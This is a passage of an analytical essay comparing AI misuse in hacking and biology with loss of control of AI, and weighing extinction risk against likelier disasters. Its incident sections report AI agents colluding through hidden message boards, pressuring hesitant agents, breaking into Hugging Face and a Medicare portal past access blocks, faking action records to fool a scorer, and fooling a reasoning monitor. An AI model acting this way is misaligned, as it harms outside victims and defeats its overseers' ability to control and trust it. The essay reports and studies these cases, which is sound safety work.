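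Anthropic has judged that no model crosses the higher threshold, but it has become less confident in that judgment over time. In June 2026 it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic reported that some of the figures the model gave were guesses, and that users who knew enough to challenge it caught its errors more often.

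Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a November exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a difficult research problem. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a model that crosses it.

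These results suggest that people with some training may be a greater worry than complete novices, because they already have hands-on skills and can tell when the AI is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. An Anthropic exercise supports this: teams of biologists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against a crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' work from the generalists'. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the five cases of worrying biology work Anthropic disclosed in September also involved scientists.

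### Models built for biology

A chatbot mostly helps people do what some expert already knows how to do. Specialised biology models, which learn from DNA and protein data instead of ordinary text, can propose designs that don't exist in nature. In 2025 researchers in California used one called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo's developers had kept its training data free of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

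Using such tools once required both programming skill and a good knowledge of biology. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now do some of the design work, which gives more people access and lets experts try far more designs. Someone still has to make and test those designs, and computers can't yet reliably predict how a new pathogen would spread among people. But Bengio and colleagues report that only 3 percent of 375 specialised tools had any safeguards of their own.

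### From no deaths to a billion

Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so an attack with it harms only those whom the bacteria reach. A contagious pathogen multiplies. If each infected person infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and 14 million in the fifteenth. The range of possible death tolls is therefore enormous:

| Event | Deaths |
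|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release, 1993 | 0 |
| American anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 |
| Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021 | about 15 million |
| A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918, with today's population | about 250 to 490 million |
| An invented case in which half of humanity catches a disease that kills 30 percent of those infected, roughly as smallpox did | about 1.2 billion |

The hypothetical case would kill about four thousand times as many people as a long American blackout, for which a rough estimate is 300,000 deaths. Like pathogens, computer worms copy themselves and escape their makers' control, but engineers can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup, which is impossible with an infected person.

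The same lack of control makes contagious weapons unattractive to most attackers. A government or a nationalist movement that released one could expect it to spread to its own people and kill them. The remaining potential attackers are mostly groups like Aum, which wanted to bring about an apocalypse, and individuals who don't care who dies. There are few of them, and so far they have rarely had the skill to carry out such an attack.

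In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The typical expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which it had already done by then. But the experts answered before the laboratory trial showed how little AI models with high scores on that test had helped novices, so 1.5 percent may be too high for the models of that time.

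### What would stop a pandemic

Even an extremely lethal disease tends to leave survivors. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control wild rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, and within two years the population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million. The population then partly recovered, as resistant rabbits bred and milder strains of the virus took over. People breed far more slowly than rabbits, so natural resistance would spread more slowly among them, but they can also take deliberate steps to protect themselves.

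Communities can limit the damage from a biological weapon by isolating themselves, as American Samoa did during the 1918 influenza pandemic, and they can start before anyone understands the disease. Medicines can also limit the damage. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, and researchers estimate that vaccination saved at least 14 million lives in the following year. AI could also shorten the time it takes to develop medicines.

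Both responses depend on noticing the disease in time. Covid-19 made people ill within days, and doctors identified it within weeks. HIV takes years to make people seriously ill, and it had been spreading for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. An engineered disease with a long silent phase could reach many communities before they knew to close their borders. Routine testing of sewage for unfamiliar genetic material might detect it sooner.

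For such reasons, most analysts expect that even a terrible engineered pandemic would not come close to causing extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical superforecaster put the chance that engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.01 percent, while the typical biosecurity expert put it at 1 percent. The hundredfold difference is a sign of how little evidence either group had, but both thought extinction very unlikely.

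In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that "mirror" bacteria might escape the usual limits on a pathogen's damage. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could also live in soil and dust, so an isolated community would not be safe. The scientists couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

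Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food, since many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. The 38 scientists thought it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and the scientists urged researchers not to try. They thought it was at least a decade away, but they made that estimate before AI was speeding up research as much as it is in 2026.

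## How loss of control differs from misuse, and cases that are both

Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person wants the harm. In June and July 2026, AI agents broke into a government website and a software company with no criminal directing them, and these cases are hard to classify as either.

### Six points of comparison

| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control of a superintelligence |
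|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | Criminals and states | A few groups and individuals | The AI itself |
| Does it adapt? | Yes, increasingly fast | The attacker does; the pathogen only evolves | Yes, perhaps faster than people can respond |
| Can people survive a failure and learn from it? | Almost always | Probably, at terrible cost | Not after a complete takeover |
| Upper bound of harm | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of deaths | Perhaps more than a billion deaths | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
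| Direct evidence | Many real attacks | Exams, laboratory trials and a few old attacks | Small incidents with much weaker systems |
| What stops it? | Patches, backups, manual operation, police | Control of materials, early detection, isolation, vaccines | Alignment, monitoring and shutdown before a takeover, or not building it |

Police can arrest criminals, and governments can threaten hostile states with sanctions, but neither works on an escaped AI unless it wants something that people can withhold. But misuse and loss of control also have much in common. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions and gives biological misuse and a sudden AI takeover the same rating on five. In both, for example, the harm comes from an AI doing something well rather than failing at a task. They differ in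 *entity*, meaning whether people or AI systems cause the harm, and in *intent*. A biological attacker means to do harm, whereas an AI only has to be competent enough to carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Cyberattacks fall in between on entity, since an AI could in theory conduct one without human involvement.

Human attackers adapt to defenses, but their weapons usually don't. The WannaCry worm couldn't look for a new flaw once a hospital had installed the patch, and a virus evolves without a plan. A misaligned AI would be both attacker and weapon, so it could notice a countermeasure and try something else within minutes. Hackers who use AI agents are gaining some of this ability too, which makes cyber misuse resemble loss of control more than biological misuse does.

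People have usually been able to learn from attacks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens. The survivors of an engineered pandemic would probably still have governments that could do the same, but after a complete AI takeover no government could. People can also learn from an AI that escapes and is caught, so whether they can learn from a failure depends mainly on how powerful the AI is at the time.

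The worst cases of misuse and loss of control differ enormously in size. Part of the gap arises because people who compare them usually assume that the criminal has something like a current model, while the runaway AI is a superintelligence. Chin also points out that arguments for a sudden takeover typically treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps that would lead to it.

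Of these threats, AI-assisted hacking has the strongest evidence and the mildest worst case. Victims report it to the authorities, while the evidence for loss of control consists of AI agents misbehaving on a small scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Twenty-one of them come from Anthropic's reports on its models, so the count depends on which companies publish incidents as well as which models misbehave. METR also found more than 100 cases of models cheating in its own tests. Cheating shows that a model sometimes acts against its developers' intentions, but not whether developers could stop a far more capable model.

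Defenders can interrupt misuse at many points. Chin maps a biological attack from the design tool, through making and releasing the pathogen, to the pandemic. Governments can limit the tool at the start and make the pandemic less severe at the end. In the map of a sudden takeover, nearly all the measures come at the start, such as halting development when models become dangerously good at automating AI research. People would have to take those measures before anything had gone badly wrong, which makes them harder to justify to anyone who doubts the danger.

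### Break-ins with no attacker behind them

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a secret code called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible.

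Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they discovered that they could leave one another messages in the names of folders on a shared server. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Others exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

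Their aim was trivial by comparison. They had already worked out how the test generated its flags, but they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flags by the permitted route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, and a few refused to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents were thus getting hesitant ones to act, much as a human criminal might. A person who had found the message board could perhaps have given the agents orders too.

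Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is mild evidence that an agent can take on aims beyond the ones its developers gave it. Wijk and colleagues, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, found faked records of agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The fakes they found were small tests, and in their written reasoning the agents discussed fooling the scorer, never people. But there was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

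This was plainly a cyber incident. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on whether people could stop the agents. OpenAI's first attempt failed. Its staff rebuilt the shared server after an outage, which erased an earlier message board, but agents created a new one on the day the rebuild was finished. The staff handling the outage didn't yet understand that agents were organising among themselves. After a security alert on 19 July, they investigated and began shutting down the test runs. By then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. OpenAI could stop its agents, but for eleven days it didn't know it needed to. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for loss of control, which seems right.

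OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if anyone had been running it on these tests. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* argued that behind the "rogue AI" headline "the real story is economics, geopolitics and governance". Poor management explains why nobody noticed, but not why hundreds of agents that were supposed to exploit one flaw in one program attacked a company instead.

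A smaller break-in a few weeks earlier began with a research task rather than a hacking exercise. OpenAI staff had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly got around repeated access blocks. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal information.

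The Medicare breach was a cyber incident caused by misalignment. It wasn't a loss of control, since nobody tried to stop the agent and failed, but nobody was watching it either. OpenAI recorded the breach almost two months later, and took another month to email a public inbox at the agency responsible. An agent trying to stay hidden and copy itself elsewhere would have had a long time to do so. The case is also hard to describe as a crime. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sought urgent advice on whether any offences had occurred. A human researcher who broke into the portal would be an obvious suspect, but here the researchers had only asked for information.

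In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company classed two as "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Anthropic's four incidents began with instructions to hack. In each, a Claude model was supposed to attack a fictional target inside a simulation. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The results varied:

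- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library from which most users of the Python programming language install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
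- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that misalignment had played a part. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls these failings "biased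 reasoning" and "recklessness".

All four were cyber incidents, and none was a loss of control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The Opus 4.7 case is the nearest to an ordinary accident, since the model attacked the wrong target without checking whether it was the right one. The setup mistake explains less of the Mythos 5 case. The same model also took unauthorised actions during a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

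Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That may not hold for other companies' models, because the Medicare agent's task was ordinary research. People have learned from these failures, though. In a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the replica was a simulation, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

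One finding suggests that learning may get harder. A monitor that checks models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness missed the Mythos 5 attack because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### A misaligned AI that uses the same weapons

An AI trying to take over would need a means, and hacking and biological weapons are obvious candidates. Chin illustrates a sudden takeover with a fictional scenario in which a superintelligence creates biological weapons, builds drones and drives humans extinct. The biological attack in that scenario is one step in a loss of control.

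Many defences work against both misuse and loss of control. A company can refuse a suspicious order for synthetic DNA without knowing whether a terrorist or an AI placed it, and a patched server keeps out both human and AI intruders. But several limits on misuse exist only because the attacker is human. Most governments fear that a contagious weapon would kill their own people, but that risk wouldn't deter an AI that no longer needed human maintainers. Novices in laboratory trials struggled partly because they couldn't recognise bad advice, but this would be much less of a problem for a superintelligence directing trained staff or robots.

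A capable AI might also have several plans. If defenders have a 90 percent chance of blocking each of three independent plans, their chance of blocking all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Their chance of stopping a terrorist who has only one plan is 90 percent. Protection against cyber and biological misuse therefore reduces the danger from a misaligned AI, but by less than it reduces the danger from people.

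Hacking would probably come early in any takeover, because it can provide money and computing power. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Mythos 5 incident. The model needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to register the address. To pay for the number, it tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. This is an example of instrumental convergence, since the model's only assigned goal was to retrieve a flag.

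The overlap also means that adding the separate risk estimates overstates the total. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic at 2 percent, whoever causes it, and the chance of an AI takeover at 3 percent. If a third of those takeovers would involve such a pandemic, the chance of at least one of the two disasters is 4 percent rather than 5, because adding the figures counts the shared cases twice.

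Misuse can also turn into loss of control, as it would if a government couldn't recall one of Dubber and Lazar's military cyber agents.

### Ruin from an obedient superintelligence

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined a world with different physics, where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,200 such people today, and police would have to stop nearly all of them indefinitely.

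Bostrom used the thought experiment of "easy nukes", in which no machine disobeys anyone, to argue that some technologies might almost guarantee the devastation of civilisation unless the world had far stronger policing and global cooperation than it has now. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, a threshold well short of extinction.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Nobody knows of one, but he suggests three candidates: engineered viruses, mirror bacteria, and easily made nuclear weapons, which could start a larger war. If such recipes exist, people might take centuries to find them, or never do so, while a superintelligence might find them quickly.

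Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. If the AI does what its user wants, it will help. A developer can train it to refuse, but Nielsen doubts that every system will keep refusing. Nearly everyone wants an AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armies and open-source developers will set different limits, and further training can undo a refusal cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of such training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

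Recent evidence supports part of this argument. Freely downloadable models soon match closed ones in hacking ability, so the developer of a safe superintelligence might not be the only one with a superintelligence for long. It's less clear that knowledge would be enough for the cultist, because many novices with AI advice failed in the laboratory. But Nielsen assumes a superintelligence that can also act in the physical world, so it could do much of the work.

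The opponents Nielsen considers strongest argue that institutions would respond as they have to earlier dangers. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen DNA orders and use superintelligent systems for defence. Nielsen fears that the danger would arrive too quickly. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. This shows that experts can be badly surprised, but not that a defence would fail. A few governments might also reach superintelligence first and use it to prevent anyone else from building ruinous weapons, though that would give them enormous power over everyone else. Who is right depends largely on whether there is a cheap weapon with no comparably cheap defence. Nielsen believes there probably is, and says that he and a sceptical acquaintance both rely on instincts that neither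 can prove.

Nielsen concludes from this argument that whether a superintelligence gets out of control isn't fundamental to the existential risk. Many AI safety researchers would dislike this conclusion. He adds that alignment research may even increase the risk, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings it sooner. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how this could happen. The company put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned, so better alignment methods would let it resume sooner. But a misaligned superintelligence could find the same recipes, and nobody would be able to refuse it anything. Nielsen gives good reasons to think that alignment isn't enough, but weaker reasons to think the world would be safer without it.

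### Smaller harms that add up to collapse

In Kasirzadeh's terms, a takeover and a recipe for ruin would each be a *decisive* risk. Her *accumulative* alternative involves harms such as cyberattacks, mass manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which a society could survive one at a time but perhaps not together.

Harms can make one another worse even when nobody plans it. In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computers nationwide. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and full recovery took about four months. Ireland coped, but with a deadlier disease and a longer outage, each emergency would have killed more people because of the other. Estimating the two death tolls separately would then have given too low a total.

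Harms accumulate only if a society does not fully recover from one before the next. For example, if each major shock removes 10 percent of a country's remaining ability to cope, and the country regains half of that loss before the next shock, its net loss is 5 percent each time. After ten shocks, it has about 60 percent of its original capacity.

Chin describes this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents interacting, and compares it to the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Trading firms had spent years handing decisions to fast algorithms. One large sell order then set off a chain of automated selling that erased almost $1 trillion in value before the market rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The crash is good evidence that slow adoption can lead to sudden failure, though the quick recovery makes it poor evidence for irreversible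 collapse.

In Chin's main example of the gradual process, people lose their jobs to AI, then their incomes, and eventually their say over their own lives. Limiting what the models can do would be hard because the abilities that replace workers are also the ones customers want. Most of the protection would have to come later, for instance by ensuring that people without jobs can still meet their needs.

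If Kasirzadeh is right, ordinary misuse contributes to existential risk even when no single attack comes close to existential, so a government would be wrong to dismiss ransomware as survivable. But almost any social problem could count as a contribution, so she needs to specify which harms compound and why people wouldn't repair the damage in time. They would have more chances to repair it during a slow decline than in a takeover.

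### What survives of the distinction

Misuse and loss of control can involve the same methods of attack, since people and AI systems can both hack computers and release viruses. The number of agents doesn't distinguish them either. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face within days, although Chin attributes a sudden takeover to a single agent and a gradual loss of control to many.

The right defense still depends on whether a person wants the harm. Arrests, sanctions and customer checks can stop a criminal, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent that broke into Medicare's portal, because its users had only asked about medical spending. That case called for training the agent better and having someone watch it.

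Whether people can recover matters even more, but that depends mostly on how powerful the AI is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without human orders, but they were still weak enough for OpenAI to shut down. In Nielsen's example, a cultist with a perfectly obedient AI might still kill nearly everyone. If AI systems remain near their present level, misuse is likely to do more damage than loss of control, because people can still switch off an agent that misbehaves. With a superintelligence, both misuse and loss of control could be irreversible.

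## How to rank an uncertain extinction risk against likelier disasters

Nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive, so a government has to weigh fairly likely disasters against one that may never happen. The standard method is to multiply the probability of each disaster by the number of people it would kill. The product is the *expected* number of deaths, the average toll if the same situation played out many times.

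### Expected deaths

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that within ten years someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 0.05 × 10 million, or 0.5 million deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so it has the same expected toll if its probability is 0.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.006 percent, or roughly one chance in 16,000. Anyone who thinks extinction is likelier than that should rank it above the pandemic.

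Cyberattacks rank a distant third. A 50 percent chance of an attack that kills 2,000 hospital patients amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. Including the economic damage raises the toll but doesn't change the ranking. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $200 billion of damage would count as about 15,000 deaths. Even if that attack were certain, the pandemic's expected toll would be about thirty times as high.

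The pandemic figure is too simple because it leaves out worse pandemics. A further 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 1.2 billion people would add 1.2 million expected deaths, more than twice the original total. Small chances of enormous harm can therefore account for most of the expected deaths from biological weapons, as well as from superintelligence.

Almost no published estimate is clearly below the 0.006 percent threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 0.01 percent (LeCun). If extinction might rank first even on LeCun's estimate, comparing total risks doesn't help much in deciding what to do.

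### What a measure would change

A government can pay to lower a risk a little but not to remove it, so it's more useful to compare how many deaths two measures would prevent for the same money than to compare the whole risks.

Suppose one measure halves the risk of the illustrative pandemic, from 5 to 2.5 percent. It saves 0.25 million lives in expectation. Another measure, at the same cost, cuts extinction risk by one hundredth of its value, for example from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. If the extinction risk is *p*, this saves *p* × 0.01 × 8.2 billion lives, which exceeds 0.25 million only if *p* is above about 0.3 percent. That threshold is fifty times higher than the first one, and it moves with the assumed effectiveness of the measure:

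| Share of extinction risk the measure removes | Extinction risk needed to beat the pandemic measure |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.03% |
| One hundredth | 0.3% |
| One thousandth | 3% |
| One ten-thousandth | 30% |

Nobody has measured how much any policy lowers extinction risk, so a government's estimate of the reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A policy might even raise the risk, if Nielsen is right that alignment research can bring dangerous AI sooner. Pandemic planners can at least learn from vaccine trials and past outbreaks. People argue far more about the probability of extinction than about how much a given measure would reduce it, but both matter equally in the calculation.

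### People who have not been born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps another billion years.

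Counting those descendants greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. In 2013 Bostrom estimated the number of future lives at 10 million billion or more, even if humans never leave Earth. With that estimate, a one-in-20-billion chance of extinction has the same expected loss of life as the illustrative pandemic. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

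Some ethicists think these people shouldn't count. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". On his view, someone who never exists hasn't lost anything, so extinction deprives only the people it kills. Critics commonly reply that most people think it wrong to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but agony, although that child doesn't exist yet. If a future person's misery counts against creating them, it is hard to explain why their happiness wouldn't count in favour.

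Others accept that future people matter but doubt that there will be so many. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that pessimism about risk undermines the case for a vast future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only about five more. With 10 billion births per century, there would be about 50 billion future people instead of 10 million billion. Ord avoids this result by expecting the dangerous period to last no more than a few centuries, a claim that needs its own defence.

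The 0.006 and 0.3 percent thresholds don't depend on this dispute, because they count only the deaths of people now alive, which extinction would put at 8.2 billion. Counting future generations matters most for someone whose estimate of extinction risk is far below those thresholds.

### Estimates of the risk

Ord also put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures are one careful author's judgements, and they cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

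In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated such risks. In the results, published in 2023, the typical superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the typical AI expert put it at 3 percent. The corresponding figures for engineered pathogens were lower, at 0.01 and 1 percent. Ord and both groups of forecasters disagree greatly about the size of the AI risk but agree that it is larger than the biological one.

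More discussion didn't close the gap. The Institute later had 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spend eight weeks examining each other's arguments about existential catastrophe from AI. The typical sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the typical worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

AI researchers' answers vary just as much. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Someone who found every respondent equally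 credible should calculate expected harm from the mean rather than the median. Using the mean more than triples the result, but it depends heavily on a minority who gave very high answers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers also reply that they asked about such outcomes in four wordings, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other.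 That makes it unlikely that the results are an accident of phrasing, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings mention extinction or something close to it.

The format of the answer can greatly affect people's estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for a percentage, their typical estimate of extinction from AI was 2 percent. When it asked for odds of "1 in" some number and gave examples of very unlikely events, the typical answer was about 1 in 30 million. AI researchers know more about the subject than most graduates, but few have practice estimating small probabilities.

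Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the other survey's median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, because people can believe that estimate and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which they already see.

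*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could hold that view because they worry about cyberattacks or lost jobs, so the result can't stand in for an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Several people inside the industry have given much higher figures. Hubinger estimated the extinction risk from future systems at more than 10 percent within a decade and described the risk from existing models as low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

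*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging such estimates would be meaningless because their timeframes and conditions differ.

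The people who volunteer a number may also be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from the researcher survey. AI models can't provide an independent estimate either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, but concluded that the answers probably reflected what people had written, including published surveys.

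| Source and date | Question | Typical or stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI in the next century | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | above 10% |

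Converting the estimates to the same period can reverse a ranking. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would be about 0.05 percent per decade. Removing one hundredth of that risk would save about 40,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the 250,000 saved by the illustrative pandemic measure. The AI experts' 3 percent would be about 0.4 percent per decade, and the extinction measure would then save slightly more lives than the pandemic measure. At Hubinger's 10 percent, it would save more than 8 million. However, the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, because most of it depends on when superintelligence arrives.

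### A ranking by 272 experts

Surveys about extinction provide little information on how AI risks compare with one another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks side by side. The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

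For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for a future with no new safety measures and again for one with "pragmatic" measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
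| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, so these figures aren't estimates of extinction, or even of mass death. They are still very high compared with forecasting tournaments, where comparable estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though the tournaments' definitions of catastrophe typically require far more deaths.

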